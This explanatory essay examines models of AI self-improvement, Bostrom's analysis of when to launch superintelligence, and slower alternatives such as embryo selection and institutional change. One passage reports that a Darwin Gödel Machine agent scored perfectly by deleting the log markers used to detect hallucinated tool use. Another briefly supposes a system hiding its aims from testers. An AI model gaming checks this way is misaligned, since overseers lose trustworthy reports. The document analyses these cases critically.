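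Variants also cost money. Lo and Zhao calculate the cheapest number of variants when each costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning and λ is 0.1. The cheapest number is nine when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, it is cheapest not to search at all. An agent that minimises cost therefore searches less on harder problems, where each attempt achieves less.

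These results depend heavily on the assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Lo and Zhao drop both in their last theorem.

### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Developers judge AI systems by tests, benchmarks and reward models, which may not capture what the developers want. In Theorem 5, the evaluator prefers variants close to a misspecified target behaviour p̃ instead of the true best behaviour p, and the variants and the learning also move towards p̃.

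Measured against p̃, the agent improves just as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, and more variants speed it up by the same amount. But its true regret settles at the regret of p̃ instead of falling to zero, and extra search only gets the agent there sooner. The evaluator's scores keep rising, so the problem can't be detected from them.

Selection can still correct the population, because reproduction depends on the real environment, not the evaluator. A lineage that already behaves correctly eventually outgrows the misled one, but its advantage in each generation is only the regret of p̃, which may be tiny. The next table applies this to the birds, whose best behaviour is 0.8 and who began at 0.5 with a regret of 0.193. It assumes the misled birds have already reached the evaluator's target.

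| Evaluator's target | Regret at that target | Generations for a correct lineage to grow from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | about 2,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.026 | about 540 |
| 0.30 | 0.534 | about 26 |

With a target of 0.30, the birds end up much worse off than they started, so selection removes them quickly. With a target of 0.75, they end up far better off, but the remaining error can persist for thousands of generations. Selection takes about four times as long to correct an error half as large. A nearly correct evaluator therefore produces mistakes that do less damage per generation but last much longer.

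The correction also has requirements that real AI development may not meet. A rival with the right behaviour must already exist, and the misled lineage's mistakes must slow its own growth. The rival then replaces the misled agent, which learns nothing. A developer that runs only one system and has no independent rival does not get this correction.

Calling this process a correction is also questionable, because the model equates the behaviour that multiplies fastest with the behaviour people intended, and the two can differ. If a chatbot that flatters its users attracts more of them than an honest one, selection on real outcomes will spread flattery. The theorem shows that selection can undo an evaluator's mistake only where the behaviour that spreads fastest also serves human purposes.

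The Darwin Gödel Machine, the 2025 system whose agents modify their own code, has already optimized for a misspecified target. Its researchers wanted to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool it never ran, and they detected it with markers in the logs. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the original problem.

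### The model beside real systems

AlphaEvolve, another system from 2025, applies the same cycle to programs. AI proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the good ones. These two early examples show that the steps in the agent-directed version of the model can run on real machines, but not that the model's rates are correct. Testing the rates would require running selection, learning and search on the same task from the same starting population, and measuring how much of the gap a typical variant closes.

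The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is a much larger example of search. It shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Lo and Zhao treat the project as an example of an agent that maximises speed whatever the cost. This makes sense when attempts run side by side, because an extra attempt adds no time. If attempts run one after another, the number of variants that gives the fastest result also costs the least.

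The proof is strong evidence that a large search can take only days to solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years. It gives little information about how much each extra agent contributed, because nobody ran the same search with 100 or 1,000 agents. OpenAI had nearly 100 agents settle a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, but it considered that problem easier, so the two results don't show how speed depends on the number of agents.

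The model also leaves out how people steered the search. In the model, variants are independent of one another and come from an agent whose ability stays the same. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After the success with the related question, they moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They had Codex, the company's coding agent, collect the best ideas from each group for the others to use. They also switched to a further trained AI model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as the work of mathematicians at OpenAI.

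The evaluator was different too. In the model, it compares all the variants in every generation and identifies the one closest to the best behaviour. Lean can certify a finished proof, but it cannot rank unfinished approaches by how promising they are. The formalisation also came after the agents had found the solution, so until then the agents and staff had to judge which ideas deserved more work.

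METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how fast AI is improving more broadly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over its whole record. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, a pace that multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year.

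METR’s estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

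METR's trend is compatible with the model but cannot confirm it. Regret in the model shrinks towards zero as behaviour approaches a fixed best value, whereas a time horizon has no fixed end point. The trend also combines the effects of everything that makes AI better, including more computing power, new training methods and human research. It is measured in months rather than generations, so it cannot be used to estimate λ or ρ.

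AI is currently better at searching for answers that pass a test than at designing the test, and in Theorem 5 the test determines where the search ends up. Training by trial and reward has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

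Lo and Zhao also hold λ, ρ, the number of variants and the evaluator constant across generations. Recursive self-improvement would change that, since a better system could learn faster or propose better variants. If λ started at 0.1 and rose by 10 per cent each generation, learning would need 12 generations instead of 22 to bring regret down to 1 per cent in the simulated environment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of such feedback. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders have limited means of checking this because Anthropic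 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Evolution in software need not be slow

All the model's results are in generations, which can be any length. The whole comparison is therefore open to the objection that natural selection may be slow in humans only because humans take 25 years to reproduce. In the simulations, selection alone needed 145 generations to reach the 1 per cent mark. If a program could copy itself and face selection once an hour, that would take six days.

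The objection is correct, and it changes the answer to Vinge's claim. A human generation lasts about 219,000 hours, so moving to hourly generations would make adaptation 219,000 times as fast. Replacing selection with a one-variant search makes it 23 times as fast in the simulations. On these figures, shortening the cycle speeds up adaptation far more than changing the search method does.

Software has other advantages that the model omits. The model's two lineages never exchange anything, whereas useful code can pass from one program to another in seconds. Blind mutation works badly in software. Farmer and Belin noted that random changes to computer viruses almost always broke them, and that the viruses of their day evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. But selection can also act on variants that AI agents write deliberately, so this weakness need not slow selection down.

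However, a cycle can't be shorter than the time its results take to arrive. An evaluator can score a program against a benchmark in minutes. Selection on real outcomes has to wait for those outcomes, and a drug's side effects or the losses from a bad investment strategy may take years to appear. This difference doesn't appear in the model because search and selection share the same generations. With an evaluator's target of 0.70, selection took about 540 generations to bring the correct lineage to half the bird population. Search could reach the wrong target in an afternoon, while selection would take about three weeks if the real consequences of each generation appeared within an hour, and 540 years if they took a year.

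## What does waiting cost, and how much risk could it justify?

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, and the people who die in that time would never benefit from the safety research that the delay allows. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs those deaths against the danger of launching too soon.

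Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some critics suggest. Without the operation, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the risk accumulates. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, but only if the patient can survive the wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else.

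That answer depends on Bostrom counting only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills some eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom had planned a second analysis that would count later generations, but he put it off and admits that it "might never get done".

### The break-even risk

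In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence today or never launch one. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, L₁ the average number they would have after a successful launch, and P the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. People survive the launch with probability 1 − P, so launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − P) × L₁ > L₀, or P < 1 − L₀/L₁

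Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so L₁ is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

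A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 people can already expect. The highest acceptable risk falls slowly at first if lives after the launch are shorter. It is still 90 per cent if people would live 400 years, but 50 per cent if they would live 80. In Bostrom's own cautious example, where people gain only 20 years on top of the original 40, it is 33 per cent.

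The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing every year of life equally, however distant. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 are worth about 18. The break-even risk then drops to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good.

Extra years may also matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He adjusts for this with a formula from health economics, which lowers the 72 per cent to 61 per cent. The adjustment is mild, since without discounting, someone who followed the formula would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double the years they had left.

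### Waiting for a safer launch

People can also delay the launch to do more safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that this research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. At 10 per cent a year, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. Meanwhile, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, a constant rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years.

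Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes enough risk to make up for the people who die before the launch. Setting the two effects equal gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P* is 18.6 per cent. People should then wait eight months if the starting risk is 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it is 50 per cent.

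When progress is slow, it can be better to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk a year, P* is 69 per cent, so in the model it is best to launch at once even at a risk of 50 per cent. If research removes half the risk every year, P* is only 3.4 per cent, but a starting risk of 50 per cent falls to that level in under four years. Long waits are best when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

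Discounting at 3 per cent changes some of these answers a great deal. If the risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year, the best choice changes from launching today to waiting 29 years. Better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. At the same discount rate, if research removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching today at a risk above 34 per cent, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that future.

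The constant death rate makes short waits look deadlier than they are. At 2.5 per cent a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. The real rate is under 0.8 per cent because most people now alive are decades from old age. Using that rate in the formula, with progress of 10 per cent a year, lowers P* from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. The best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because today's population would age in the meantime. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short therefore depends a good deal on assuming a constant death rate.

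### Reaching the capability first, then pausing

Bostrom also argues that safety research will vary in pace. Until a superintelligence is ready to launch, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. In a typical scenario, he assumes research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that.

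On these numbers, waiting 16 months after the system is ready cuts the risk by nearly half, and waiting another five years cuts the remaining risk by less than a quarter. A short pause at that stage, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reduces the risk more than the same time spent earlier.

In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years. Launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and research cuts that risk by 5 per cent a year until the system is ready. The best plan is then to pause for 16 months, which lowers the risk at launch to 20 per cent. If people could also choose when the system is ready, the best plan in the model would be to have it at once and pause for the same 16 months. They would launch five years sooner, but with a 26 per cent risk. The earlier launch would avoid five years of ordinary deaths and raise the chance of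 killing everyone by six percentage points.

The case for hurrying depends on a burst of progress after the system is ready. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but he assumes the rates of progress rather than measuring them. The most valuable months might also be less productive than he supposes if the system hid its aims from its testers.

Bostrom also models a case in which nobody knows the true risk. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent, and a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test. Even these weak tests help, because people can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. In the scenario with a five-year lead time, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years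 to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 per cent to 17.3. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. He adds that tests are only useful if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

An early launch suits people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less time to wait or less to lose. Many theories of public policy give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, and Bostrom concludes that doing so would shorten the best delay. But this depends on who counts as worse off. If a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little, as some people think, an early launch mainly threatens the young, and the best launch date is much later.

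Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development may move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends. A short moratorium may also become permanent, or require an enforcement system that stays in place after it is no longer needed.

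He is most comfortable with a pause by a single leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, while his scenarios often call for a pause of more than a year. Competition between developers may therefore encourage the "swift to harbor" half of his strategy and rule out the "slow to berth" half. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

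### Whose lives, and whose decision?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the restriction to existing people in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works as "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as merely what one moral view implies, while policymakers read the paper as a reason to hurry. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to similar criticism by saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies.

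This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy holds only if future generations do not count.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't address consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a related objection that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He also expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That may be realistic, but the surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient risks their own life, while a developer who launches a superintelligence also risks the lives of everyone who would have refused.

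According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, P, the probability that a launch kills everyone, can also stand for the share of humanity that it would be expected to kill. One participant in the discussion gave an example. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, so the launch would also pass the simplest model's test, though most people would find it monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

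Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling the resulting risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that the outcome would be extremely unequal. He is right about the model, but the table of break-even risks in his paper is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". By making his other two points, he concedes the critic's point that average life expectancy leaves out things that matter a great deal.

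**Would superintelligence deliver long life?** Participants also doubted that everyone would get the extra years. If people who survive the launch have only a 10 per cent chance of gaining 1,400-year lives, and otherwise keep their 40 years, the average after a successful launch is 176 years. The break-even risk then falls from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it falls to 25 per cent. One participant imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and a risk of about one in 80,000 would cancel the gain.

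Another participant pointed out that survival might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formulas give life after a successful launch a positive value, so they leave out this possibility. He also notes that a superintelligence with bad aims might not kill everyone, which would make launching less risky.

**Children and the future of humanity.** Many people care about more than their own lifespan. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents'. Häggström points out that this only covers relatives who are already alive. In the discussion, Bostrom accepted that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

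Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. One participant reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for them. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent.

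### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³. By this estimate, delay looks very bad, because each second before people settle those stars loses about 100 trillion potential lives.

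But extinction would be far worse, because it would lose all of them. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save the same amount on average. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that such a cut would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

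That wait is the most such a reduction could be worth, not a recommendation. If research steadily lowers the risk, most of the benefit comes much sooner. The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent. The first two rows use Bostrom's 2026 timing model without discounting, and the last two assume the future lasts a billion years.

| Who counts | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
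|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| People now alive, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 5 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| Everyone who might ever live, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| Everyone who might ever live, if there are no other dangers | about 1,400 years | 160 years | 27 years |

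The recommended delay depends almost entirely on whose interests count when research is slow, but when research is fast, it is less than ten years in each of the first three rows. The third row shows that even someone who cares about the whole future should not wait indefinitely, because the dangers that accumulate with time eventually outweigh the remaining benefit of research.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) models the same kind of trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total danger, because making a launch somewhat safer may lead such actors to launch sooner.

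Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, argues that *Astronomical Waste* does not justify any delay. In his view, the paper's argument applies to an asteroid strike that would wipe out complex life on Earth, but AI systems capable of destroying humanity would probably outlive it, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the stars. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but that intelligent life from Earth would still have a vast future. He therefore weighs the danger to existing people against the lives that AI could save.

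He would, for example, accept a delay of one year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a delay of ten years to reduce it by one percentage point. Arithmetic supports both judgements if only existing people count. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur from all causes in 16 months.

Barnett's argument depends on the AI civilisation having value of its own. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that only biological minds can matter morally. But even if machines can matter, these particular machines might not, since intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Barnett also argues that, whether or not these machines matter, anyone who delays AI for the sake of the distant future has to show that the delay would permanently improve that future, not just postpone the same transition. He thinks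 nobody can predict effects over such periods. This is a serious problem for estimates of what will happen in a billion years, but it also weakens confident forecasts of 1,400-year lives.

Barnett also doubts that a delay would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and corrected it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and that a halt would mostly interrupt this process. This is a good argument about faults that people can discover through small accidents. It is less reassuring about a launch that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

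## Could slower routes do the job instead?

The case for hurrying to build autonomous AI holds only if nothing else could do the same work in time. People could instead rely on biological evolution, enhance themselves, improve their institutions, or use AI tools that don't act on their own. Each of these could be slower than autonomous AI and still be fast enough to solve the problem it is meant for.

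Without intervention, biological evolution is too slow for any deadline this century, because even a strongly favoured gene variant barely becomes more common in a hundred years.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the form of human enhancement closest to ordinary medicine. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read DNA from each embryo, as clinics already do to avoid diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Many genetic variants influence intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects from large studies and add them up into a polygenic score, and parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

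In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples, assuming that IQ differences among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then have an IQ 11.5 points higher, on average, than a random one. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic, though gains could build up over several generations.

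The 11.5 points require a score that ranks the embryos perfectly. If a real score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ across the population, the expected gain is roughly:

gain = e × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and e is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the average. For ten embryos, e is 1.54. The formula halves R² because siblings show half the genetic variance of the population. Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to an R² of 50 per cent.

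Later estimates are lower. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit for ten embryos at nine points, because common variants explain about a third of the differences in current intelligence scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at six points, using a study of siblings to remove the effects of family background, which can make a polygenic score look more accurate than it is. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts the average accuracy of polygenic scores across traits at 10 per cent.

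| R² | Where the figure comes from | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect ranking | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | Branwen's upper limit | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 14% | Upper limit from the sibling study | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 10% | Average polygenic score, all traits | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 4.9% | An existing IQ score that *Science fictions* cites | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

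Few couples produce even ten healthy embryos, so the last column is out of reach for nearly everyone.

Companies already sell embryo selection by estimated IQ. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be about seven points above a random one. That is more than the sibling study allows and well below Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

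*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025) found that people whose polygenic scores were three standard deviations above average had an advantage of one to two standard deviations in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. But only about one person in 740 has a score that high, and the highest-scoring of ten embryos is typically only 1.1 standard deviations above the family's average.

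Actual gains would probably be smaller than the table shows. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of embryo screening for disease, shows that earlier work overestimated the benefits by ignoring embryos that fail to implant. Estimates of IQ gains have the same problem. If each of ten embryos had an even chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain would fall from 6.1 points to 4.4. According to Porneso, most scores also come from studies of Europeans and predict less well for people of other ancestries. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that current evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this kind of screening.

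### Waiting for the children to grow up

A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund human intelligence amplification, points out that an enhanced child born today would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Selection over four generations would take about a century.

Shulman and Bostrom described a way to compress those generations, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds could fit into five years. The resulting children would be less closely related to their parents than usual, and avoiding inbreeding would require many donors or devoting some of the selection to preventing it. The children would still need two decades to grow up.

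The 2026 article *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* defends this kind of research. It argues that geneticists probably already know enough to make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect, and that the missing piece is stem-cell technology. The first claim goes well beyond the evidence on polygenic scores, which have only been tested on the ordinary range of human genomes. The article concedes that the work would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but argues that it is still worth doing.

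Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives, and that its arrival means catastrophe unless enhanced people have already found a way to prevent one. If extra research lets them succeed in year 40 instead of year 50, it lowers the risk by:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points

At 10 per cent a year, the reduction is about one point. Either reduction would be a large benefit for a small field. But on the same assumptions, AGI has an 87 per cent chance of arriving before year 40 even at the lower rate, so enhancement would come too late in most cases unless something else delayed AGI.

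The article also expresses doubt that AGI is close, arguing that AI has gained most of its abilities by copying human work. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that claim harder to believe, since there was no human solution to copy.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. According to the same article, it probably would not be quicker in practice without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can study millions of living people to learn which variants are associated with intelligence, but nobody has comparable data on brain interventions. Each experiment could take months or years, and adult brains are less flexible than children's. Bostrom was also sceptical of brain-computer interfaces. According to *SRG 4*, from an online reading group on his *Superintelligence*, he thought that they carry serious health risks, that eyes and ears are already hard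 to improve on, and that the brain's own limits would remain.

### Smarter people as a substitute for AI

As part of their case for banning superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making people smarter so that they can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's aims match what people want. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book, they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and know when they really had a solution. Such people would also start with ordinary human motives, whereas an AI might not.

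A six-point IQ gain would not produce anyone like that. It is smaller than the typical eight-point difference between one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs iterated selection, gene editing or something equally untried.

If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* says enhanced people are unlikely to win a race against AI, and compares the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. It says that AI companies must shut down first, and that the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* describes a second benefit of enhancement: if cleverer people made science and medicine advance quickly, there would be less reason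 to rush AI.

But cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, left open whether iterated selection would help or harm. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but many more brilliant researchers might speed up AI development more than safety work, because AI development is easier to divide among many people. This worry would carry less weight if a ban on AI were already in force.

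Critics also object to enhancement itself. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the charge of eugenics in its title. Eugenics was the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and governments pursued it through forced sterilisation. A couple who choose among their own embryos are not doing that. But Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life, so a legal choice can still not feel free. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, raises the problem of inequality, as some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

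The inequality objection gets stronger as the gain gets larger. If the gain is only three to six points, wealthy parents may mostly be wasting their money. If iterated selection worked, a small group could acquire an enormous advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, and would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. That plan makes enhancement depend on good institutions, which are supposed to be a separate route.

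### How fast can institutions change?

Institutions can change quickly, as IVF shows. Before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, public approval of IVF was about as low as approval of embryo testing for intelligence has been in surveys (13 to 28 per cent). Approval of IVF rose dramatically after her birth, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Attitudes to screening for intelligence may already be more favourable than those surveys suggest. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61 per cent of people in a new study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

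Lead is an example of delay. People had known for centuries that it was poisonous, yet exposure in Britain and the United States got worse from the First World War until the early 1970s, as one participant in the *SRG 4* discussion noted. The average amount of lead in American teenagers' blood then fell from about 10 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 2 in the early 1990s. The participant roughly calculated that this added perhaps five IQ points.

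That gain is about as large as parents could get by choosing among ten embryos, but it reached a whole generation in some 15 years and required no new biology. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, possibly because of better nutrition, smaller families and less lead, though the rise may be ending. Higher test scores don't necessarily mean an equal improvement in the ability to solve hard problems. Even so, ordinary public policy compares well with embryo selection as a way of making a population cleverer.

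With lead, most of the delay came before governments acted. Supporters of IVF could show sceptics a healthy baby, but lead did its damage slowly and invisibly, and no single child's test score could prove the harm. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes institutions will deal with advanced AI before it does visible damage.

Institutions can also help groups think better. Bostrom's examples include better communication, incentives for the right work, and ways of pooling what many people know. He thought a large enough network of people might even become superintelligent. One participant in the discussion suggested that organisations of people using ever better weak AI could become superintelligent while keeping AI under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

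### AI that answers without acting

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that people don't have to choose between superintelligence and dying of today's diseases. They say gene therapy and cancer vaccines are advancing without superintelligence, and that narrow AI, which works in one field, could speed them up. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one such tool. For people who would die before the cures arrive, they suggest preserving the brain until medicine can revive it.

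They don't estimate how fast this would be, and nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. They claim only that these methods together offer the sick better odds than a superintelligence, which follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put that risk at 5 per cent would need to know how many years narrow AI would add to the wait.

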